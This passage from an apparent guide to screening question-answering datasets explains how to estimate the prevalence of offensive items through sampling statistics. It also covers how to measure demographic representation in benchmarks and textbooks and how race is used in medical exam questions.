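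If a sample of 300 items contains no bad ones, the upper limit for the whole dataset is about 1 per cent, or 100 bad items in 10,000. Even with 100 bad items, about one in twenty samples of 300 would be clean, so drawing new samples until one is clean would give a misleading result.

A reviewer who corrects a bad item in the sample still cannot count the sample as clean, because the correction does almost nothing about bad items elsewhere in the dataset. With one bad item, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3, so one bad item in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

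### Allowing for readers who miss things

The rule of three assumes that readers notice every bad item they read, which the tests of reviewers make very doubtful. If their detection rate is d, a randomly chosen item leads to a correct flag with probability d × p. Putting d × p in place of p gives

upper limit = 3 / (d × n).

If readers detect 60 per cent of bad items and flag none of the 300 they read, the upper limit on the share of bad items is about 1.7 per cent, or 166 items in 10,000. If a team measured that detection rate by planting 30 bad items and the readers found 18, the true rate could be as low as about 41 per cent, which would raise the limit to 2.4 per cent.

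The table shows how many items a team must read, without finding anything bad, to reach a given limit.

| Upper limit on prevalence | Bad items possible in 100,000 | Readers detect 100% | Readers detect 80% | Readers detect 60% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 5,000 | 60 | 75 | 100 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 150 | 188 | 250 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 375 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 600 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 5,000 |

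At 30 seconds each, 500 items take about four hours and 5,000 take about 42.

The required sample size depends on the size of the dataset only if the sample is a large part of it. In a dataset of 10,000, readers who never miss a bad item must read about 2,600 items, rather than 3,000, and find none bad to reach the 0.1 per cent limit. To be 95 per cent sure that the dataset has no bad items at all, they would have to read 9,500. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches...* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem for countries that want to show their cattle are free of a disease, where certainty would require a perfect test on every animal.

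A dataset as small as KLEAR (287 questions) is best read in full. This removes sampling uncertainty but not readers' errors. If three items were bad and readers had a 60 per cent chance of noticing each one, they would miss all three about 6 per cent of the time. That figure assumes the misses are independent, but a reader who doesn't know a particular slur will miss it every time it appears.

### When software labels the sample

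A language model can label a much larger sample than people can, but it also produces false alarms. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day to estimate how often users see forbidden content. If f is the false alarm rate, the share of items that the model flags is d × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

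prevalence = (share flagged − f) / (d − f).

The filter in the report's first example flagged 239 of 10,000 items, with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. The formula correctly gives the share of bad items as (0.0239 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 0.5 per cent. But if the team had measured the false alarm rate as 2.2 per cent, it would have estimated 24 bad items instead of 50, and at 1.8 per cent it would have estimated 75. To measure that rate to within 0.2 percentage points, the team would need to run the filter on nearly 19,000 items that people had already judged acceptable. When bad items are this rare, it is much easier to have people check every flag in the sample and count only the confirmed ones.

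If the software flags nothing, neither this formula nor any other correction can recover the true prevalence, because a check that cannot recognise the problem gives the same result as a good check on clean data. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case, in which an automatic check on conversations with AI agents flagged nothing in one dataset.

### Sampling by subject or source

A random sample of the whole dataset may include very few items from a small subject. In a dataset with 16,000 mathematics items, 3,000 science items and 1,000 history items, a sample of 300 would contain only about 15 history items, even though history is where a screener would most expect slurs and demeaning claims. If all 15 are clean, the upper limit for history is still 18 per cent, or about 180 bad items.

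Stratified sampling means dividing the dataset into groups and drawing a random sample from each. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains that it gives a more precise estimate than a simple random sample when the groups differ a lot but the members within each group are similar. Subjects are sensible groups for a school dataset, but sources are better if, say, half the questions come from a recent textbook and half from scans of old exam papers.

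It is best to add items from the small groups without reading fewer from the large ones. If the team read 85 more history items, for a total of 100, and all were clean, the limit for history would fall to 3 per cent, or 30 items. Reading 100 items from each subject could give the same limit for history with no extra work, but it would raise the limit for the whole dataset from 1 to 2.4 per cent, because most items are in mathematics and only 100 of those would be read.

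The team must weight the results by the size of each group. If 3 of the 100 history items are bad and the 285 others are clean, the unweighted share of bad items is 0.8 per cent. The correct, weighted estimate is 3 per cent of the 1,000 history items, which is 30 items, or 0.15 per cent of the dataset.

Filter scores can guide sampling in a similar way. Pinterest gives content with a high risk score a greater chance of selection, but adds a small constant so that every item has some chance. It then weights each selected item by the inverse of its chance, so an item with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 items. This finds more bad items for the same amount of reading, and the estimate still covers the whole collection.

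Items that share a passage need more care. Reading all four questions on each of 75 passages also makes 300 items, but they provide less information than 300 separate ones, because an offensive passage spoils all four of its questions. Stevenson gives the factor by which such grouping reduces the effective sample, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ.

Here b is the number of items read from each group, and ρ measures how similar the items in a group are, from 0 (no more similar than any other items) to 1 (identical). With b = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 300 items count as only 120 and the limit rises from 1 to 2.5 per cent. If every fault were in the passages, ρ would be 1 and the 300 items would count as only 75. Drawing items at random from the whole file largely avoids this loss.

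### Why reading the flagged items is not enough

Reviewers who read only the items a filter flagged learn about its precision but not its detection rate. In the earlier example of 20,000 items, the filter flagged 431, of which 32 were bad. Reviewers would see the same 32 bad items whether the filter detected 80 per cent of all bad items and missed 8, or detected only 10 per cent and missed 288.

To tell these cases apart, someone has to read a sample of the 19,569 items that the tool did not flag. A small sample with no bad items can rule out the possibility that they are common, but when they are rare, it cannot show that the tool catches most of them. If a sample of 300 contains no bad items, as many as 195 could remain, so the tool's detection rate could be as low as 14 per cent. Showing that the rate is at least 80 per cent would require reading about 5,500 items and finding none bad,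 which would take about 46 hours, even if the readers never missed a bad item.

User complaints have the same weakness as flags. At Pinterest, estimated prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, and Dobi and colleagues point out that many harms go unreported.

### Estimating the total from two checks

Two separate checks of the same items can also give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose one reader finds 30 bad items and another finds 24, and 12 items are on both lists. The second reader found 12 of the first reader's 30, or 40 per cent. If the second reader also found 40 per cent of all bad items, the total is 24 / 0.4, or 60. As a formula,

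total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = (30 × 24) / 12 = 60.

Together the readers found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different items, so both missed about 18 of the estimated 60. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many of the next catch are marked.

The method assumes that items the first reader missed are no harder for the second reader to find. This is seldom true. If the dataset also contained 40 polite stereotypes that neither reader recognises, their lists and the estimate of 60 would not change, but the true total would be 100, with 58 items missed by both. A milder version of this error occurs whenever some items are easier to find than others. Both readers tend to find the easy ones, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

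The estimate can be too high if the readers specialise. One who looks mainly for sexual content and one who looks mainly for racism will find few of the same items. False alarms also inflate the estimate, so the team should remove them from both lists first. Small numbers make the estimate less certain still. With 9 shared items instead of 12, it would be 80.

A word list and a toxicity scorer are a poor pair because both depend heavily on offensive vocabulary. A human reader and a language model with written criteria are more likely to make different mistakes. Even then, treating the estimate as a minimum is safest.

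### An example from practice: SyllabusQA

*SyllabusQA* (Fernandez, Scarlatos and Lan, 2024) is a dataset of 5,078 questions and answers about university course rules, such as exam dates. More than 200 paid workers wrote them from 63 course descriptions. To screen for offensive content, the team read a random subset of each worker's questions and answers and ran automatic checks, such as the free program profanity-check.

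Sampling from every worker is a good design, because one careless or malicious person could write dozens of bad items. It works best at catching workers who write many bad items. But if a worker wrote 14 items and only one was offensive, someone reading two at random would miss it 86 per cent of the time.

The software adds less than it may seem to, because it probably shares many of the weaknesses of a word list. Its developer explains in *Building a Better Profanity Detection Library with scikit-learn* that it was trained on tweets and Wikipedia discussion comments and classifies a text by how often each word occurs. It has trouble with unusual spellings such as "b1tch".

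Fernandez and colleagues describe the screening in one sentence and don't report how many items they read or how many they found offensive, so a reader cannot calculate an upper limit on the number of offensive items in the dataset. If they had read two items from each of 200 workers and found all 400 clean, the dataset could still contain up to about 38 offensive items. With five clean items from each worker, the limit would be about 15. The team warns that the data may be biased, since it did not record the workers' backgrounds. Reading items one at a time would not reveal this kind of bias.

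### China's thresholds for training data

China has set numerical pass marks for the data that companies use to train public AI services. TC260, the country's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, introduced them in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, keeps the same figures but puts the two content checks in an appendix of reference methods.

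The rules cover 31 kinds of risk, including pornography and discrimination by ethnicity or gender, but also copyright infringement and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The table applies the pass marks to a dataset of 20,000 items.

| Check | Pass mark | Bad items that could pass, if the check makes no errors |
|---|---|---:|
| Random sample from each source, before and after collection | At most 5% bad | 1,000 |
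| At least 4,000 items read by people | At least 96% acceptable | 800 |
| At least 10% of the data checked by software | At least 98% acceptable | 400 |

The sample of 4,000 is large enough for a strict test. If all 4,000 items were clean, the upper limit on the true prevalence would be 0.075 per cent, or 15 items in 20,000. But the pass mark allows 160 bad items in the sample. With exactly 160, the true prevalence could be about 4.6 per cent, even with perfect readers. If readers detect only 60 per cent of bad items, a dataset of 20,000 with about 1,330 bad items would be on the borderline of passing. All 31 risks count towards a single rate, so a dataset could pass even if all its bad items were ethnic slurs.

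The software check has a different fault, which is that its result depends on the tool used. The tool that flagged 431 of 20,000 items would fail the dataset, because 2.2 per cent is above the 2 per cent limit, even though only 40 items are bad. A tool that flags nothing would pass any dataset. TC260 requires a list of at least 10,000 keywords and classifiers that cover all 31 risks, but it sets no minimum detection rate. A company can also guarantee a pass by deleting everything its software flags and then running the same software again.

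Companies must filter all their training data before use, so the pass marks are not the only protection. The final checks are meant for vast collections that consist largely of web text. Judging by Mendu and colleagues' figure for Common Crawl, 96 per cent is roughly what some raw web data would score on toxicity alone. Schoolbook questions should do far better. They may also never be checked, because the 4,000 items come from all the training data of one type. If a company has a billion texts of that type, the sample will most likely include nothing from a dataset of 20,000 questions.

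A stricter rule applies to data that people have labelled to teach a model particular tasks. Workers must check a sample from each batch by hand, and a single illegal or harmful item invalidates the whole batch. The rule's strictness depends on the sample size, which neither document specifies. A batch with 1 per cent bad items would pass about 61 per cent of the time with a sample of 50 items, but only 5 per cent of the time with a sample of 300.

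## Measuring who appears in the dataset as a whole

Reading questions one at a time cannot reveal a skew like that of the female nurses and male engineers. Zahra and colleagues found a real case in SimpleQA, where 117 of the 4,326 questions ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. They traced all 117 to one contributor. Someone reading a random batch of 50 questions would see one or two of these and have no reason to object.

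Counting SimpleQA's questions by country reveals the cluster about Colombian founding dates, but the count could be mistaken for evidence of better coverage of the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Questions about the Global South make up 8.4 per cent of the dataset with Colombia and 5.4 per cent without it. The founding dates raise the share but test very little knowledge of Colombia.

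A skew in a test set also affects what the total score measures. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks models for lists of facts, 78 per cent of the content concerns North America. Models did worst on Africa and Asia, but these results barely change their overall scores.

### How to count

A team should choose the groups, the baseline and the range it will tolerate before it counts anything. It also has to count combinations of attributes. The 600 nurse and engineer problems contain 300 women and 300 men, so a count by sex alone would show balance. The skew appears only in a table of sex by job. For medical questions, the equivalent is a table of patients' race by diagnosis.

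| What to count | Method | Common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and other gendered words | Search for matched pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother" | Unequal lists; older texts that use "he" for anybody |
| First names | Look up each name in a register that gives the sex of its bearers | An American register is a poor guide to Taiwanese or Nigerian names |
| Real people | Match names to a database of notable people | Software matches an invented character to a famous namesake |
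| Places | Extract place names and assign them to countries | "Georgia" and "Jordan" have several meanings |
| Religions | Search for faiths, festivals, clergy and places of worship | "Mass" in physics questions |
| Occupations | Search for job titles and record the sex of each person | Jobs that the text describes without naming, as in "she teaches" |

The results also depend on whether the unit counted is a person or an appearance. *SONIC-O1* (2026), a test of how well models understand videos, counts appearances, so the same person can count many times. It considers this appropriate because models are tested on each appearance, but warns that the result is not a census of people. In a reading dataset, a character in a passage with four questions could be counted four times to measure what a model will encounter, or once to measure what the writers chose.

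Some people will remain unclassified, and the team should report how many. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a dataset about teaching pupils with challenging behaviour, draws on 518 descriptions of pupils or groups of pupils in research papers. Of these, 47.7 per cent describe male pupils, 24.3 per cent describe female pupils and 25.1 per cent give no gender. If all the unknown cases were female, female cases would slightly outnumber male ones. That is unlikely, but readers can assess the possibility only because *TutorCaseBench* reports the share of unknown cases.

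Labelling errors matter most for small groups. *NAMESAKES* (2026), which tests whether image generators have memorised what named people look like, used a language model to label the gender and race of 1,269 public figures. Of 100 people checked by hand, 99 were labelled correctly. At that rate, the whole dataset would contain about 13 mistakes, which would hardly affect the count of 938 White people but could make the count of 3 Indigenous people meaningless.

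### Thirty benchmark papers and twenty datasets

*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examines 30 benchmarks, which are datasets for testing and comparing models. Twenty were the most cited in a large online catalogue, and the other ten appeared most often in reports on leading or popular language models. Nine of the 30, including RACE and ScienceQA, consist of school, exam or science questions.

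The team first studied the papers that introduced these benchmarks. One of its three members coded all 30 papers with a questionnaire, and 12 outside readers divided the papers among themselves for a second coding. The average kappa between the two codings was 0.78. The main results use the team member's answers.

Human annotators wrote, answered or labelled questions for 29 of the 30 benchmarks. Of the 29 papers describing these benchmarks, 17 give no information about the annotators' backgrounds. None of the 29 gives the annotators' gender or ethnicity. The study reports that none gives their age either, although its appendix shows that an outside reader found age in one paper. Half of the 30 papers give no criteria for choosing annotators. The papers that give the annotators' location name only the United States, Canada or North America in general.

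Only three papers clearly point out social bias in their data. WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, measures gender bias in models trained on its questions. The documentation for QuAC, a set of questions in dialogue form, mentions a possible bias towards famous men. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, acknowledges that its question writers tended to call scientists "he". Two readers checked each paper and agreed that none reported a measure of toxicity. About two thirds of the papers use the word "diverse" or "diversity", but only to describe things like topics, answers and vocabulary, never the range of people shown.

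The papers for ScienceQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (a test covering 57 subjects) lack all four details the study looked for: the language of the questions, the criteria for choosing annotators, the annotators' backgrounds and any discussion of bias or toxicity. These omissions are good evidence of poor reporting but weaker evidence of poor checking, since a team can check its questions without mentioning it. Deciding what counts as a discussion of bias also took judgement. The outside readers found such a discussion in four papers, but Kraft and colleagues rejected cases such as one where the dataset's makers had only balanced how often each answer was correct.

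The second part of the study covers the questions themselves in 20 of the 30 datasets. Some datasets already identify the Wikipedia article behind each question. For the rest, the team used entity linking, where software finds names in a text and matches them to entries in Wikidata, a free database connected to Wikipedia. They looked up gender, occupation, religion and location in each entry. They examined the test part of each dataset, or the development part if the test questions were secret, so the results don't cover the much larger training parts.

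Men appeared much more often than women in the datasets based on Wikipedia. The team concluded that the everyday-knowledge and school datasets also default to male and Western examples, though WinoGrande and HellaSwag, another everyday-knowledge test, were the most balanced. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data. Most of the places named were in North America and Western Europe, and US states appeared 317 times in ScienceQA alone.

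The school and science datasets provided very different amounts of evidence:

| Dataset | Linked entries | With a gender | With a religion | With map coordinates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ScienceQA | 2,339 | 453 | 101 | 554 |
| RACE | 1,350 | 411 | 145 | 349 |
| GSM8K | 1,096 | 787 | 90 | 77 |
| ARC | 695 | 54 | 12 | 111 |
| GPQA | 310 | 16 | 3 | 28 |
| OpenBookQA | 282 | 2 | 2 | 57 |

OpenBookQA has only two people, too few to show a gender skew, so the team left it and similar datasets out of its gender comparison. GSM8K has plenty of entries, but its stories are mostly about invented people with only a first name, such as a child who sells hair clips, and they have no Wikidata entry. The study still found occupations for 602 of the linked entries. The ten most common for men include several kinds of athlete, while those for women are mainly kinds of entertainer. Many of these occupations,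 and many of the 90 religions, probably belong to famous namesakes rather than to anyone in the problems. The gender counts are more reliable because a namesake is usually of the same sex.

### Recounting CommonsenseQA

Counting gendered words avoids confusing people who share a name. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, entity linking found only 28 male and 5 female entries, so Kraft and colleagues also searched the questions for gendered words. They found 179 questions with "he", "man" or "his" and 49 with "she", "woman", "her" or "hers".

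If no question is in both groups, the male share is 179 / 228, or 78.5 per cent. With p for the share and n for the number of questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

which is 5.3 percentage points here. The range is therefore about 73 to 84 per cent, far from an even split. Because the team searched every question in the part it examined, this margin does not describe the accuracy of the count. It shows how much the share might vary if the same writers produced another set of questions.

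The female word list includes "her", which can correspond to either "his" or "him", but the male list leaves out "him", so it probably misses some questions. Questions that mention both sexes count in both groups, which makes the imbalance look smaller. If there were 20 of them, removing them would leave 159 male questions and 29 female ones, or 85 per cent male. Both corrections would increase the imbalance, so the study's conclusion about this dataset seems to hold.

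### What entity linking missed

Linking produced fewer than 100 entries for MMLU, all for things like parts of the body and types of cell. The team excluded the dataset, explaining that MMLU was designed to include knowledge not found on Wikipedia. This cannot fully explain the result, because MMLU has entire subjects on American history and world religions.

People who read the questions found much more. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators examine 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three people judging each. They found that 28 per cent of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of those that required regional knowledge, 84.9 per cent concerned North America or Europe. A screener who assumed that a lack of linked names meant the questions were neutral would have missed this.

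The results also varied greatly by subject. The annotators marked 68 per cent of humanities questions as culturally specific, but only about 3 per cent of science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions. They marked every question in the subject "Moral Scenarios", apparently because the instructions refer to moral standards in the United States. One repeated sentence can give a whole subject a national bias. The overall figure of 28 per cent gives every subject equal weight, although some have many more questions than others.

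Kraft and colleagues also left out MATH (a set of competition problems), a biomedical dataset and all three datasets with pictures, because these would have needed specialist knowledge or much more labelling. Their results for mathematics therefore come from GSM8K alone. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia studied datasets with pictures in *Gender and racial bias in visual question answering datasets* (2022). They point out that models can learn to answer from the wording without using the picture, for example by calling a green banana yellow. If the training questions link certain answers with women or an ethnic group, a model could pick up the stereotype in the same way.

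### Forty years of American textbooks

Adukia and Harrison (2026), in *Separation of Church and State Curricula?*, counted people in words and pictures. They scanned 261 American textbooks, containing about 16 million words, that were in use between 1980 and 2022. The books covered reading, science and social studies for third and fifth grades. Some came from public schools in Texas and California, and the others from three conservative Christian publishers that supply private schools and homeschooling families.

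After extracting the text with OCR, they counted gendered words and used American government records to estimate people's sex from their first names. They matched famous people to a database of biographies and coded their race by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, described each pictured character's apparent sex, apparent race, actions and surroundings. Other software measured how light or dark each face was.

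| | California | Texas | Christian publishers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Female share of gendered words | 39% | 42% | 26% |
| Women among famous people | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Pictured characters: female | 25% | 26% | 17% |
| Pictured characters: male | 43% | 44% | 45% |
| Pictured characters: sex unclear | 32% | 30% | 38% |
| White people among famous people | 83% | 83% | 92% |
| White people among pictured characters | 51% | 57% | 72% |

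Many characters of unclear sex are probably animals or people whose faces are hidden. Without them, the female share of pictured characters is about 37 per cent in the books from both states and 27 per cent in the Christian ones. Faces in the Christian books are lighter on average, even among characters of the same race.

Counting mentions instead of books can change who seems important. Adukia and Harrison rank famous people by the number of books that mention them, which puts Franklin D. Roosevelt sixteenth in Texas. By total mentions, he would come second among the 20 people on the list, because 20 books mention him a total of 454 times.

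Women and men also appeared in different contexts. The study used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. Female pronouns were closer to words such as "mother" and "wife", and male pronouns to "army" and "troops". In all three collections, the words most typical of women were at least as positive as those most typical of men, but less active and less powerful. The pictures showed the same pattern, often more strongly. A dataset of a few thousand short questions is probably too small for this method, but a team can still tabulate what women and men do in the questions.

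Three people labelled each character in a sample to test Gemini. Excluding unclear cases, Gemini matched the majority label for sex on 92 per cent of characters and for race on 89 per cent. Including those cases lowered agreement to 86 per cent for sex and 73 per cent for race. In a separate sample of faces, the human labellers agreed with each other less about race than about sex. Race counts from pictures therefore need wider margins of error than sex counts.

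Margins of error must also allow for similarities within a book, just as they must for items that share a passage. The female share of gendered words was 9.5 percentage points lower in the Christian books than in the Californian ones after controlling for subject, grade and year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 points. The analysis used 2,521 observations, one for each year that a book was in use, from only 261 books. Adukia and Harrison calculated the interval by book to avoid treating repeated observations of the same book as new evidence.

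### Choosing a baseline

Whether a group appears too seldom depends on the baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the conclusion. The obvious baseline is the population, but the team has to decide which one. According to Adukia and Harrison, about 70 per cent of American pupils in religious private schools or taught at home are White, compared with 21 per cent in California's public schools and 26 per cent in those of Texas. The Christian books, with 72 per cent White characters, therefore roughly match their own readers, while the public-school books show far too many White people relative to theirs. If the books are compared with each other instead, the Christian ones are the outlier. These comparisons with pupils are rough because the pupil figures are recent and many of the books are old.

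For real people, the historical record is a better baseline than an even split between men and women, because questions about American presidents, for example, can't be half about women. But no neutral list of historically important people exists, and Wikidata partly reflects who writes Wikipedia. The people named in the official syllabus are a more useful comparison, because the team can see which additional people the question writers chose. If a team also applies the historical baseline to invented characters, the team can use it to excuse almost any skew.

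Equal shares work well for the sex of invented characters, since women and men are about equally common in the population. They make little sense for religions or ethnic groups. With 20 ethnic groups, equal shares would give each group 5 per cent of the characters, whether it had ten million members or ten thousand.

It is best to use different baselines for real people and invented characters. For invented characters, the team can use equal shares for sex and the population of the intended users for ethnicity, religion and place. For real people, it can use the syllabus. If two reasonable baselines lead to different conclusions, the team should report both.

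Population shares are too demanding a standard for very small groups. If a group makes up 0.5 per cent of the population and a dataset has 300 invented characters, the expected number from that group is 1.5. Even without bias, there is a 22 per cent chance that none will appear. For such groups, it is more useful to set a minimum number of items that include them and to check what roles they have, because a minority that appears only in questions about the distant past is poorly represented even if its share is right.

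### When the subject explains the skew

Dataset makers may object that a skew reflects the subject matter. A physics dataset that names the discoverers of laws will contain mostly men, as will a history dataset about generals, and changing the names would make the questions factually wrong.

The textbooks partly support this objection. The female share of gendered words was about 11 percentage points lower in science books than in reading books, and 21 points lower in social studies books. Adukia and Harrison suggest that one reason is women's historical exclusion from many of the roles these subjects emphasise, such as the presidency.

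But a book's subject doesn't fully explain its gender balance. Writers of reading books can choose their characters freely, and the public-school ones used nearly equal numbers of female and male words, while the female share in the Christian ones was only 41 per cent. Even the public-school reading books pictured fewer female than male characters. Teaching science doesn't require picturing mostly men, since in the study's regression the female share of pictured characters was about 5 percentage points higher in science books than in reading books.

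Writers of history textbooks also have some choice about whom to include. Abigail Adams, an early US president's wife known for her letters, appears in 18 of the Californian books. She is among the 20 most widely mentioned people in that collection but not in the other two. The 20 most widely mentioned people in the Christian publishers' books are all White men.

A team can test the objection by separating items whose subject matter determines who is mentioned from items whose writer could choose. Suppose a physics dataset mentions 200 people, 155 of them men. Sixty are scientists whose laws or experiments the questions cover, and 57 of these are men. The other 140 are invented people who push crates and throw balls, and 98 of them (70 per cent) are men. The history of physics may explain the imbalance among the scientists, but it cannot explain the one among the invented people.

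A skew can change the result of a test even when the subject fully justifies it. When Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models using only the culturally specific MMLU questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank compared with the full sample. When they used only the remaining questions, the average was 3.4. A history test centred on the United States may therefore test American history fairly but still be a poor way to choose a model for schools in Brazil.

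## A worked case: race in medical exam questions

Medical exam questions often begin with a vignette, a short description of a patient. Here is an invented example: "A 34-year-old Black woman has had a dry cough for three months. A chest X-ray shows swollen lymph nodes on both sides. What is the most likely diagnosis?" The answer is sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs and is more common among Black Americans than White Americans. The item is acceptable because the X-ray supports the diagnosis and the wording does not demean anyone.

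Now suppose the dataset has 12 questions about sarcoidosis, and the patient is Black in all of them. If the disease were three times as common among Black people as among everyone else, and Black people made up 13 per cent of the population, their share of the patients would be

(0.13 × 3) / (0.13 × 3 + 0.87) = 31 per cent.

The chance that 12 real patients picked at random would all be Black is less than one in a million. A student or a model could learn from these questions to answer "sarcoidosis" whenever a Black patient has a cough, and to overlook the disease in everyone else.

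Such patterns matter for AI because some datasets for AI models are made from medical exam questions. The best known is MedQA, published in 2020. Ahmed and Sadka's *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral* reports that it contains more than 61,000 questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan.

### Three audits

Ripp and Braun (2017) examined a popular bank of practice questions for Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). They recorded which groups each question named, whether race was a routine description or central to the question, and whether the question linked race to genetic difference. Race or ethnicity came up in 455 questions (20.6 per cent). Their abstract gives the total number of questions as both 2,211 and 2,011, but only 2,211 fits that percentage.

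White people accounted for 85.8 per cent of the mentions, Black people for 9.7 per cent and Asian people for 3.2 per cent. Hispanic and Native American people accounted for 0.6 per cent each, which suggests about three mentions per group. The share of routine mentions differed between groups, as did the link with genetics.

*Race, Ethnicity, and Immigration Status in a Medical Licensing Educational Resource* (Cerdeña, Jaswaney and Plaisime, 2021) later found a different pattern in a question bank for Step 2, which tests clinical knowledge. The study searched all 3,537 questions that the company UWorld offered in the summer of 2020. Of these, 83 mentioned race or ethnicity and 40 mentioned immigration status. Black people were mentioned most often. The study's text gives 49 mentions, but its table gives 59, which matches the table's percentages.

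Two of the three researchers coded these 123 questions independently, with a kappa of 0.64, and the third settled disagreements. Their codes included three for what race or immigration status does in a question:

- **Clue** (55 questions): it points to the right answer, as when a patient short of breath is Black to suggest long-standing high blood pressure.
- **Distraction** (15 questions): it points to a wrong answer.
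- **Descriptive** (22 questions): it has no clear connection with any answer.

In 16 of the 22 descriptive cases, the patient was White. The explanation of the answer rarely mentioned again that a patient was White. The odds that race was mentioned only in the question, rather than in both the question and the explanation, were nearly ten times as high for White patients, although the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 38. In this bank, then, "White" was mostly descriptive, while mentions of other races tended to carry medical meaning.

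The explanations called diseases "more common in" or "associated with" certain groups without mentioning living conditions or access to care. Eight questions described treatment that varied by race, such as restricting salt for Black patients. Questions about immigrants often implied missed vaccinations, infection or a poor diet. One linked migration from North Africa to a vitamin deficiency, on the assumption that the patient had lived mainly on corn.

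The researchers found no significant relation between these three codes and the share of users who answered correctly. Very few questions had one of these codes, so this is weak evidence that the clues had no effect.

The third audit, *Diversity Audit of Medical School Examination Questions* (2023), is mainly about missing patient details. It covers 3,566 questions that three medical schools on two continents used in 2018. Patients appeared in 1,537 of them. The questions usually gave the patient's age (89.4 per cent) and sex (93.9 per cent), but seldom ethnicity (7.2 per cent), sexual identity (1.1 per cent) or disability (0.1 per cent). None mentioned religion.

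| | Ripp and Braun | Cerdeña and colleagues | *Diversity Audit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Practice questions, Step 1 | Practice questions, Step 2 | Exams at three medical schools |
| Questions | 2,211 | 3,537 | 3,566 |
| Share that mention race or ethnicity | 20.6% | 2.3% | About 3% |
| Main finding | Most mentions are of White people | Race other than White often serves as a clue | Most patients have only an age and a sex |

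The large difference between the two question banks may come from the exams they prepare for or, as Cerdeña and colleagues suggest, from a deliberate effort to remove race. A screener who sampled 300 questions at random from the Step 2 bank would find about seven that mention race or ethnicity, too few to reveal any link with particular diseases. It is better to search the whole dataset for racial and ethnic terms, read every match, and tabulate race by diagnosis.

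### When a patient's race is relevant

The case for using race as a clue is statistical. How likely a disease is after a medical finding depends on how common it was beforehand:

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the finding occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose a disease affects 3 in 1,000 people in one group and 1 in 1,000 in another, and an X-ray finding has a likelihood ratio of 100. A patient with that finding has a 23 per cent chance of having the disease in the first group and 9 per cent in the second. A doctor who ignored the difference in how common the disease is would be leaving out relevant information.

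Critics reply that race is usually a stand-in for something a doctor could find out directly. Cerdeña and colleagues want questions to give the patient's family history, vaccinations or diet instead. They accept that migration from a place where an infection is common can be an important sign of risk. But some explanations in the bank named areas as broad as "Latin America, Africa, or Asia", from which a doctor can infer very little about one patient.

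The exam's position lies between these views. USMLE (2019) treats race as a social construct with no link to biology or susceptibility to disease, but accepts that ancestry, if known, may matter. It also calls for such details to come from the patient, not from a doctor's assumption. The distinction between race and ancestry is hard to apply. Sickle cell trait is more common in people with ancestors from certain regions, so a question may reasonably mention ancestry, but Cerdeña and colleagues found that "ancestry" in the bank often meant something as broad as "Asian". A writer could replace "Black" with "of African ancestry" throughout a dataset without removing any of the shortcuts.

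Researchers also disagree about mentions of race that serve no medical purpose. Ripp and Braun think routine mentions risk contributing to bias, and would name race only where a group's social experiences affect its health. Cerdeña and colleagues advise keeping race as a description that does not suggest a disease, because readers tend to imagine a patient of unstated race as White. A question about a Black man with a broken wrist would therefore be acceptable to Cerdeña and colleagues but not to Ripp and Braun.

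Using race to distract test-takers from the right answer is also contentious. The item-writing guide of the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which co-sponsors the exam, allows patient characteristics that are clinically relevant or that improve the wrong answer options, as quoted in the American Board of Radiology's *Guidelines for sex and gender term usage* (2025). Using race this way can reinforce a stereotype or work against it. In one UWorld question, doctors suspect sarcoidosis in a Black patient and give him steroids, which worsen the fungal infection he actually has. Someone who had learned the shortcut from the 12 invented questions would get this one wrong and might learn from the mistake.

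A screener cannot settle the medical dispute, but can use the three codes to record how each question uses race. Where race is a clue, a medical expert should check whether the link between race and the condition is real and whether a more specific fact would serve better. Where race is only a description, the screener should count how often each group appears, to see whether all groups are also shown as patients with ordinary complaints. If only White patients are, the dataset is skewed even if every clue is medically sound.

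### The licensing exam's own review

In November 2019 the USMLE programme announced that it was reviewing all its questions and cases to remove those that might reflect bias or perpetuate stereotypes. It expected the work to take three to four years and intended to publish annual updates. In the meantime, it would start presenting any mention of race or ethnicity in its questions as the patient's own description.

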